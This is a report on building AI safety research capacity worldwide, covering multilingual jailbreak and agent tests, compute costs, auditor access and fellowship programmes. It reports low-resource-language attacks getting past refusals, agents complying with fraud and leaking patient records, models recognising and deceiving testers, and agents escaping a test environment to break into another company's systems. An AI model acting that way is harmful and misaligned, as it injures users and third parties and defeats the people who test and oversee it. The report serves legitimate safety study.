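The pattern reversed on privacy, where English scored about 8% below the best other language with one model and about 14% below it with the other. Researchers testing only in English would not have found this gap. Stricter English annotators might explain some of it, but Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in content.

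### What the judge missed

The judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Japanese was the worst at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. These rates make the judge look better than it was, because most responses were easy to label. On one set of 400 Japanese responses from the first model, people found 81 unacceptable. The judge passed 40 of those, so it missed about half of the failures even though it disagreed with people about acceptability only 10% of the time. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30.

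The judge's usual mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Other failures took local knowledge to spot. For example, the judge also passed a response in which a model refused a request in Farsi for defence secrets, but ended by recommending that the user share such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers.

The exercise had serious limits. The results come from a single run per language, though the teams repeated some tests in English, Japanese and Mandarin to check for consistency. Farsi and Telugu each had one annotator. South Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier labels. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it, so a difference of a few points between languages means little given all these problems. The difference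 between 64% and 26% is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it comes from one model that is now old.

### Agents, and a judge that does worse than guessing

The Network's next exercise, from July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The main aim was to improve testing methods, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two agents, each tested on 156 tasks in nine languages. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and all the tools were simulated. Some users asked for something harmful, while others made innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely.

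The larger agent behaved safely on 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one on 23%. Across both agents, the rate of safe behaviour was about 40% in English, 37% in Hindi and 35% in Kiswahili. The larger agent did about 25 points worse in Telugu than in English, but the smaller agent showed no consistent advantage in English. Some of the Telugu gap came from a lack of ability, since on tasks about sensitive information the larger agent failed for technical reasons about 14% of the time in Telugu and 1.3% in English.

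Two other models served as judges. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Telugu the rate was 35–40% for both judges. The institutes also published these figures:

| Language | Fraud, larger judge | Fraud, smaller judge | Leaks, larger judge | Leaks, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
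| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

Mandarin looks worst here, contrary to the overall finding. But the Mandarin figures seem to include responses that people could not classify, and the main comparison leaves those responses out.

In Kiswahili, the automated judges disagreed with people on about 40% of tasks. Since the agents passed only about 35% of them, a judge that always answered "fail" would have done slightly better. Automated scoring is the cheapest way to cover many languages, but in this exercise it was close to useless for Kiswahili. The samples are small, the agents ran each task once, and translating the tools' code introduced errors, so the ranking of languages could easily change, although the gap between Kiswahili and French looks too large for those two to switch places.

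### Has the language gap closed?

In September 2026 Gaikwad published a test that anyone can repeat on a good laptop in about two hours. He machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used another Meta model to label the responses safe or unsafe. He then dropped 25 requests about copyrighted text, leaving 75 per language, because the model could not write Yoruba song lyrics even if it did not refuse.

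None of the 75 requests in English produced an unsafe response, compared with 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages. The counts ranged from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. Gaikwad calculates that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 770 tries. But he treats the 375 as separate requests, when they are the same 75 in five languages, so comparing the languages request by request is more reliable. If Swahili and English were equally safe, chance would produce eight unsafe responses in Swahili and none in English about once in 256 tries. For Tagalog's five against none, it would be once in 32.

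The machine's labels are a bigger worry because no native speaker checked them. Judges in the joint exercises were usually too lenient, so the machine could have missed real failures as easily as it flagged false ones.

Even 9.3% is far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured in 2023, when they put harmful requests to GPT-4 in low-resource languages. Gaikwad attributes the drop to two more years of multilingual safety training and to developers feeding reported failures back into their models. That is plausible, but he used a different model and different requests, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much models have improved.

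Better evidence of improvement comes from Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a joint project of the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. They reran MultiJail, an older benchmark that had once shown large gaps between languages, on 13 newer models. Unsafe responses made up 24.5% of the total in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% in four high-resource languages, a difference that chance could explain. The models varied a lot:

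| Model | Extra unsafe responses in low-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |

The model Gaikwad chose had the largest gap of the 13, so his result is weak evidence about the leading models. It may still matter to many people, because someone with little money and weak hardware is most likely to run a small open-weight model.

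MultiJail is also public, and developers are good at fixing what they can easily measure. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) suspect that developers fixed the kind of failures MultiJail measures. They cite a 2026 replication which found that leading companies had mostly fixed failures on single requests in low-resource languages. In longer conversations, 42–71% of responses were still harmful, depending on the model and language. Without a comparable figure for English, that range doesn't show a gap between languages. But their paper, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, also reports an audit of 20 safety datasets, which found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili. A developer could easily overlook failures on those topics in those languages.

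In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models refused harmful requests less often in seven African languages than in English. Some models gave more harmful answers as a result, while others gave fewer, partly because they had not understood the question. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests a reason for the lower refusal rates. In the models studied, harmful prompts in low-resource languages connected only weakly to the patterns that English safety training had produced. This evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the weak connection causes the failures.

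The gap on simple requests has mostly closed for the best models. It seems most likely to remain in longer conversations, smaller models and agents.

### Harms that depend on place

Even when translated perfectly, an American test still reflects American concerns. In the agent exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks, some of them about M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone. In one, the user asked the agent to pose as phone company staff and deceive a customer. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, so that failure was due to language.

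In another task, the user asked the agent to pose as a salesperson and give a customer instructions for paying by phone. Both agents complied in English and Telugu. The request looks harmless to anyone unfamiliar with mobile-money fraud, and a tester in California might never have thought to write it. Still, one of the judge models flagged the problem in English, so at least one model had the relevant knowledge. Two tasks are too few to show how common either failure is.

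Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect on a larger scale by moving American scenarios to South Korea. One model refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Another answered a request about illegal guns in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon. Overall, Korean settings lowered the harm score by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the Korean language lowered it by about 10. The researchers had expected local detail to make models less safe. In TukaBench, local detail did reduce refusals, and prompts adapted to African settings drew the fewest, so a result from one region does not reliably predict the result in another.

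Laws and politics vary too. The Cantonese annotator, who worked in Canada, had to judge a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Earlier work on Chinese models, cited in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), identified risks that English benchmarks did not cover, including political sensitivity and culturally specific misinformation.

Weak institutions can make the same model failure more harmful. For example, the larger agent in the Kiswahili tests shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. A hospital with a careful records office might stop this, and a strong regulator might punish it, but where neither exists, nobody may notice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, warns that AI can leave such communities "dependent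 on systems built without them in mind". The UN's scientific panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, as Onmanorama (2026) reports. Neither joint exercise could measure how much weak institutions add to the harm, because the tools were simulated and caused no real harm.

Institutions also affect which failures developers hear about. Gaikwad notes that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. If a farmer in northern Nigeria loses money to AI-assisted fraud and no newspaper or regulator records it in English, the model's developers will probably never hear about it.

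### What developers can do by themselves

Much of this does not require more countries to do safety research. Scale AI used native Korean speakers, many with advanced degrees, to rewrite its prompts. TukaBench came from a team at a Canadian institute and Microsoft, with Nigerian writers and native-speaking translators. Technical fixes can also help. After the poor Telugu results, the Canadian annotators tried a small safety filter, which flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of those about sensitive information. They do not report a false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how usable the filter would be.

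Some of the most serious safety problems depend little on location. The UN panel warns that models can recognise when they are being tested and deceive their testers, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. Agents in the joint exercise sometimes showed that they knew they were in a simulation, in both Hindi and English. A model that hides its abilities from testers in London will presumably hide them from testers in Nairobi too. Involving more countries would help with this problem mainly by adding skilled researchers, and a few well-funded teams with full access to the models might achieve more than twenty teams without that access.

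The weakness of relying on developers is that they decide which languages are worth paying for, and contractors usually answer the questions they are given. Contractors can suggest new harms to consider if a company asks, but a company that doesn't know what it is missing may not ask. Even ROK-FORTRESS was not purely a developer's project, since Korean policy experts decided how severe each kind of harm was.

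Gaikwad lists three findings that would count against his argument. The first is that an automated attacker working from an English list of harms finds as many local harms as local testers do. The second is that the harms English tests miss are scattered at random across languages and countries. The third is that reports of failures reach developers as quickly from other languages as from English. His experiment bears only on the second. He translated an English list, so he could not have discovered a harm that the list left out.

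Kenya's ten tasks come closer to testing the main claim, but there are far too few of them. A proper test would give hired speakers and independent local researchers the same budget and compare what they found. Without that comparison, the case that testers need to be independent of the developers rests mostly on analogies with cash machines and oximeters, though the case that they need to know the language and the place is fairly strong.

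### Better research or fairer research

Supporters of wider participation often combine two arguments, one of which is that it improves research. That argument depends on results, so it would favour Scale AI's contractors if they could find the same failures as a Kenyan institute at half the price. It also gives rich countries a selfish motive to take part, since the joint exercise exposed a privacy weakness in English.

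The other reason is fairness. People who have to live with a system should have some say in what counts as safe, and they deserve protection as good as anyone else's. This is a moral claim, so it holds even if local testers find nothing new. Developers may get excellent data by hiring annotators in Nairobi and still make every decision in San Francisco.

The two reasons can also justify funding work in different places. A funder looking for new failures would start with widely spoken languages that have had little testing but already have trained researchers, perhaps Hausa or Telugu. Small language communities have a stronger claim on grounds of fairness, even if testing there would only confirm failures that researchers already know about.

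Governments also have a practical reason to test AI systems. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's November 2026 brief, notes that test sets made with native speakers let a country check how a system performs in its own languages. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics needs that information about the model it plans to buy, even if the results wouldn't interest researchers elsewhere.

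## What resources does AI safety research need?

Some AI safety research needs only an ordinary computer, while some is possible only inside the company that built the model. Most projects between these extremes use far less computing power than training a frontier model. An H100 GPU rented for $2.95 an hour, or about $71 a day, on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a similar hourly price of $2.82.

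### Desk research and black-box tests

Policy research needs very little compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a frontier developer should divide its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. A single economist in Texas wrote the paper, using Anthropic's Claude to do algebra and write simulation code under the author's direction. Data on how developers use their compute is harder to get. One frontier developer's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, but Gan's 5% figure for the safety share comes from a scenario.

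*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is based on public documents and conversations with experts. The researchers' institutions are in Cambridge, Brussels, London and Massachusetts, where such conversations are probably much easier to arrange than in Accra.

Black-box testing can be almost as cheap. Gaikwad ran his six-language safety test on an Apple computer with 24 gigabytes of memory, so repeating it costs little more than the electricity. Having native speakers check the automated labels would cost more. It would take two and a half hours per language at two minutes per response, and someone would have to find and pay a Yoruba speaker willing to read answers to harmful requests.

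Companies usually charge for their models by the token. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests AI research assistants, not safety, but its detailed accounts are a useful guide to prices. The paper reports spending $1,611 on Claude Opus 4.8 to build 144 test cases. Running all the cases cost $30 on Qwen's research system and $307 on OpenAI's. The $1,611 covers only the 48 topics kept from 240 candidates. At the same average cost per topic, the first and most expensive step alone would have cost about $6,500 for all 240.

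### Looking inside models and training them

White-box research on open-weight models takes more hardware, mainly because the model has to fit in the chips' memory. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small programs called probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether its answer was a lie. The probes had at most 30,000 parameters, but the four models they examined had 24 to 72 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up 144 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100 chips.

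Most university groups don't have the hardware to run larger open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, and even at one byte each they don't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s. A researcher who wants to study the model's internals would need two such servers. Compressing the model further would make it fit on one, but could change the internal activity the researcher wants to study.

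Training experiments on small models can take little compute. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) studied methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They predicted mathematically that the model's preference for the better answer would keep growing without limit under DPO, a popular method, but settle at a fixed level under another, IPO. They confirmed this on seven small models, using one A100 GPU per run, and reported a total of about 153 GPU-hours.

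That total is probably too low. It covers about 214 runs, but one of the paper's comparisons alone takes 240 (eight methods, three models and two kinds of data, with five repeats of each combination). Still, five times as many GPU-hours would cost less than $2,300 even at the price of an H100, which is a newer and faster chip than the A100.

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used two H100 GPUs to make models of up to 8 billion parameters safer. They told each model that a request was harmful, collected its refusals, removed the unsafe ones with a classifier and trained the model on the rest. In the smallest Qwen3 model, this cut harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 68% to 40%, while the average score on reasoning tests fell by only one point. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues at Princeton (2026) trained one agent to write code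 and another to check it, and kept adjusting the rewards for both. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tests by as much as 52%.

Training a model from scratch costs more, but it lets researchers control everything the model learns from. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from short, timed test runs to estimate that four H100 GPUs could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in eight days, and a version with 6.9 billion parameters in 69 days.

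### Long tests of agents, and work on frontier models

Agents are expensive to test because they take many steps on each task, and each step uses more tokens. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt real AI research, costs over $300 in model fees and about $360 in A100 GPU time.

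*FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to agents in a long simulation. A run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus, plus up to $50 for scoring. The researchers used subscriptions at about $220 a month for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and guessed that paying per token might have cost ten times as much.

Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a careful study needs to repeat each test. Terminal-Bench has each agent attempt each of its 89 tasks five times, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). Testing five agents five times each at $300 per full run would cost $7,500.

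A safety test of similar length should cost about as much to run as these benchmarks, though none of them is a safety benchmark. People also have to read the results. The Network's agent exercise had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which makes 1,404 records per agent. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 234 hours per agent.

| Kind of research | Example | What it used | Approximate cost |
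|---|---|---|---|
| Small multilingual test | Gaikwad | One consumer computer for two hours | Almost nothing |
| Black-box test of a commercial system | *DRBench Pro* | 144 cases | $30 to $307 |
| Training experiments, 4–9 billion parameters | Xu and colleagues | 153 GPU-hours (A100) | Up to $450 |
| Safety training, 0.6–8 billion parameters | Lee, Park and colleagues | Two H100s | $142 a day |
| One run of an agent benchmark | *ResearchGym* | Model fees and one A100 | $660 |
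| Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch | Khandelwal and colleagues | 768 GPU-hours (H100) | $2,270 |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | Khandelwal and colleagues | 6,624 GPU-hours (H100) | $19,500 |
| Study of the internals of DeepSeek's R1 | None | 16 H100s | $1,130 a day |

The table has no row for unreleased frontier models because outsiders can't buy access to them. Gan's assumption that safety research uses 5% of a developer's compute gives a rough idea of what that work might cost inside a developer. If the share held for Anthropic, safety research would account for about $500 million of the company's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion.

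Chips can also be hard to rent, even for researchers who can afford the listed price. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its prices for contracts of three months or longer assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. A company can plan for shortages and advance payments more easily than a doctoral student with a small grant can.

### What academics have to work with

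In an April 2024 survey, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing resources they could use for a project. They typically had access to four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days to use them.

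Access to GPUs varied widely between places. A researcher in Oman had trouble finding any, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming chips in a desktop computer. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so it can't give reliable figures for any region. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on a 2024 survey with the same figures, which suggests little has replaced it.

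*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46, because a few projects used very large clusters. The median project had four contributors and took 123 days.

They also compared 140 papers with what their authors said privately. In 46% of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out, and in 15% they had used fewer. Published budgets like the 153 GPU-hours are therefore better read as minimums.

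Four GPUs are enough for a lot of safety research, and could complete 153 GPU-hours of work in less than two days. The shortage is worse where many people share GPUs, which also happens in rich countries. Australian research institutions have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

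### What small and open models leave out

Small models are useful for testing methods and sometimes for correcting explanations from richer laboratories. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Researchers at first credited its success mainly to a new training objective. Three years later, more controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

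A small model can be a poor guide to a large one. Lee, Park and colleagues found large differences even among models that fit on a single chip. Before any extra safety training, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 66% of the requests in the StrongReject test, compared with 36% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Someone who could afford only the smallest model would have greatly overestimated how often the larger ones gave harmful responses. Researchers using a small model can also underestimate a problem, because some worrying behaviour, such as recognising a test and acting differently in it, depends on abilities that a small model may lack.

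Large open-weight models fill part of this gap. Researchers can also rerun the same version of an open-weight model years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that developers are sharing less about their data and designs, but that users can independently evaluate models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Llama was already the most common model in the papers Hao and colleagues examined.

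Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so researchers who want to study the internals of a model with a new dangerous skill may have to wait about half a year after the skill first appears. That delay is acceptable for slow work on how models represent lies, but it is too long for the research to influence the release of the first model with that skill.

Equally capable models can also behave differently, because their developers may have used different data, rewards and safeguards. An open-weight model may deceive its testers when a closed one does not, or the reverse. Research on open-weight models can show that a failure is possible and how to look for it, but it can't establish that a particular closed model is free of that failure.

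### Why black-box access is often too little

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and lets testers see some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and special versions of the model.

Testers need more than a model's outputs, partly because some behaviour is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can calculate the probability of a given dangerous answer directly.

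Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities from outsiders. If the public version refuses to discuss a pathogen, they can't tell whether the model could provide useful information about it. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting evaluators test a version without refusals or filters. This is still black-box access, but only the developer can provide it.

A model may also have goals that its answers don't reveal. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective trained into a model. A team with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. With so few teams, differences in skill could also explain the result. Other work they cite found that probes of a model's internal activity were only slightly better than black-box methods at detecting deception.

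In their own, more systematic experiments, they varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask and how large a probe the auditor could train, then measured how well each combination worked on three tasks.

In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, and data and compute mattered more than access. In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question, and access to the model's internals was decisive for catching this. In the third, the auditor looked for lies by large language models. Seeing one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, while more data and compute helped modestly. More access did not always help when the probe's training data did not include that kind of lie.

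These results mean that an auditor can sometimes make up for poor access with more questions or a larger probe. But the first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, and other methods might do better with the same resources. Training the probes also required full access and correct labels, which an outside auditor of a closed model would not have.

Time and contract terms also limit audits, and more GPUs would not remove those limits. Britain's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI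 could remove non-public information from their report.

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious. Outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its design, and a version without refusals could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with technical controls, confidentiality agreements and supervised work on site. For now, developers largely decide who gets access. The British and American government institutes get some of the deepest access before release, and METR and Apollo Research have taken part in pilots.

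### Is compute the main constraint?

Many proposals for wider participation assume that researchers mainly lack compute. Hao and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited papers, although the number of GPUs alone mattered less. But rich institutions also have famous professors and better connections, which attract citations too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers leading language processing conferences, reaches the more sceptical conclusion stated in its title.

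Surveys of researchers can't settle what resources AI safety research needs, because they miss people who gave up before becoming researchers for lack of a supervisor, a salary or a GPU. Those who remain have usually found a supervisor and an income already, so they naturally complain about hardware.

For a typical project, renting four H100s day and night for 123 days would cost about $35,000. The same money would pay four people about $2,150 each a month over that period. In Boston, salaries would cost far more than the chips. Chip rental costs much the same everywhere, so where researchers earn a few hundred dollars a month, the chips could cost several times as much as salaries. Compute is therefore a more serious obstacle in poor countries than the experience of rich universities suggests.

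But a first safety project doesn't need four H100s for four months. Several of the examples above cost less than $1,000 in computing, and a beginner would find it much harder to choose a worthwhile question, notice a flawed result and get honest criticism than to pay for computing. Okolo and Raji describe universities that have AI courses but too few specialised teachers, which fits this view, though they don't measure how much research the shortage prevents. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also raises the question of whether researchers at poorer institutions will know how to use national computing facilities once they have access.

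AI safety research also needs stable institutions, because tests have to be repeated. A test in Hausa that nobody repeats after the grant ends will soon be out of date, however many GPU-hours the first round had. Hao and colleagues found no consistent link between a country's income per head and its number of funded papers, and they think institutional support and policy matter more than wealth. Governments had funded about 85% of the papers with a known type of funder, but this is weak evidence because only 15% of papers named a funder.

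The main constraint probably changes as a research group develops. Newcomers most often lack supervision and a steady income. A group that has both will soon run short of compute if it wants to test agents repeatedly or train models with more than a few billion parameters. Even a group with plenty of compute needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model's internals or test a model before release.

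## How can training and expertise be shared?

People starting out in AI safety research usually need a supervisor and an income before they need much computing power. Universities, charities and governments offer both across borders through courses, fellowships, grants and joint projects. Most of the programmes that reach the Global South are small and new, and their organisers report how many people they have trained far more often than what those people did next.

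### What newcomers have to learn

Published methods are the easiest kind of expertise to share. A student in Dhaka can download a paper on probes, its code and an open-weight model on the same day as a student in Boston. A course helps mainly by putting the material in order and giving people a reason to finish it.

Research skill is harder to pass on because experienced researchers can't write most of it down. They notice when a question is too vague to answer, distrust a result that looks too clean, and know when to abandon a project. Beginners mostly learn to do this from someone who criticises their work regularly for months.

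Only part of evaluation practice is public. Anyone can read how the Network ran its multilingual tests, but testers also have to learn how to brief annotators, when to overrule an automated judge and what to do with a dangerous finding. The Kenyan team presumably learned some of this by doing the joint exercises with other institutes.

Advising a government also requires knowledge of how it works, which foreign experts seldom have. An official choosing a hospital chatbot in Jakarta needs an adviser who can interpret the chatbot's test results and knows which department writes the contract.

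### Courses and mentored fellowships

Online courses reach the most people. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) describes Women Elevate, a 26-hour Saudi programme that runs over five or six weeks and ends with a Microsoft certificate in AI basics. In a year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The organisers report a completion rate of 89%, which must exclude most registrants, since 6,000 is 21% of 29,000. India offers foreign officials about 10,000 fully funded training places a year, including some on AI courses. Neither scheme teaches AI safety, but both could prepare people for safety training.

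South Africa has courses closer to AI safety. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists three certificate courses on AI ethics and governance with the universities of Cape Town, Pretoria and the Witwatersrand, and a free online course with more than 1,000 registrants. The center also paid for five African women to attend the Cape Town course. The University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security plans more technical training, with an honours-level course in AI safety and workshops on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to the university's *About the Hub*.

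Mentored fellowships teach research skill more directly. From January to April 2026, the non-profit AI Safety South Africa ran one in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. Research managers guided them day to day. Two fellows built a tool to test whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another built a benchmark to test whether agents share private information only when appropriate. The fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African.

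The costs are unusually clear because the organisers raised money on Manifund, a site where donors choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) puts the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of that, or roughly $3,100 per fellow per month, while compute made up 2%, or about $400 per fellow. The company Lambda also provided GPU time. The published budget includes pay for research managers but has no line for mentors, who presumably volunteered or had their time donated by their employers.

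Other fellowships focus more on policy. ILINA, a Kenyan programme for Africans who want to work on catastrophic risks from AI, has a governance track and a technical track, according to the 2026 listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. It is seeking a stipend of $12,000 per fellow to bring its pay into line with similar fellowships elsewhere, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship for four researchers who all have, or are studying for, a doctorate from a Southern African university. That condition favours people who already have ties to a university in the region.

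In Southeast Asia, the non-profit AI Safety Asia has a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. The organisation also held six roundtables that informed Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report on 11 countries. Trainees who worked on reports like this would get practice in policy research and have something to show an employer.

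### Paying researchers where they are

In a joint doctorate, a student usually enrols at a university at home, has a second supervisor abroad and spends part of the degree in that supervisor's laboratory. This takes years and costs far more than a fellowship, but the student builds a long working relationship abroad while keeping a place at home.

A foreign funder can also pay doctoral students to stay at their own universities, as the Cooperative AI Foundation sometimes does. Claude Formanek held one of its doctoral fellowships while studying at the University of Cape Town, and in 2026 he was a research manager for the Cape Town fellows, so funding one student helped train ten more. Competition for these awards is growing. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) reports 240 applications, 35% more than in 2025.

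Research grants open to foreign applicants do the same for established groups. The largest scheme described here is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with backing from Canadian public bodies, charities and companies including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, giving £27 million in total, or about £450,000 each. Its staff helped all the shortlisted applicants improve their plans, including the 41 who received no funding.

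The 60 projects are in only eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). This may reflect a bias towards rich countries, but the figures don't prove it. Only 7.5% of applications succeeded, and at that rate a country that sent five average applications would have had a 68% chance of getting nothing. Data on applications and awards by country would show whether success rates differ.

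The rules may also have discouraged some people. Applicants needed an institution, so someone who had just finished a fellowship and had no post could not apply alone. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defines an academic institution as one eligible for money from its country's main research funding agency. In a country with a weak agency, or none, eligibility could be awkward to prove.

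| Programme | Applied or registered | Funded or finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women Elevate (online course) | 29,000 | 6,000 | 21% |
| Alignment Project (research grants) | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

These shares aren't directly comparable, because registering for a course takes a minute and writing a grant proposal takes weeks. Still, a programme that rejects 99 of every 100 applicants probably rejects some good ones. A hundred more fellows at Cape Town prices would cost about $2 million, as much as three or four average Alignment Project grants, but finding enough mentors for them would be harder than raising the money.

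Funders also change their plans. In February 2026 UK AISI expected to open a second round of its Alignment Project that summer. *The Alignment Project*, the programme's page, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute has already funded at least one African group. Its Challenge Fund, which is open to foreign universities and non-profits, awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on evaluation methods. That was more than the $117,000 in general support the group had received from Open Philanthropy, an American funder.

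### Learning inside an institute or a ministry

A residency puts a visiting researcher inside a laboratory for several months. A secondment lets an employee work at another institute while keeping their job at home. Either can teach what outsiders rarely see, such as how an institute negotiates with a developer or decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish. Shorter research visits are cheaper and suit people who already share a project.

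Secondments between AI safety institutes require both countries to have an institute. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said in February 2026 that his country was the only Global South member of the Network, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, Podar, Baffour and colleagues asked richer states to help set up more institutes through partnerships and fellowships. They wanted a feasibility study within six months and the first results within two years.

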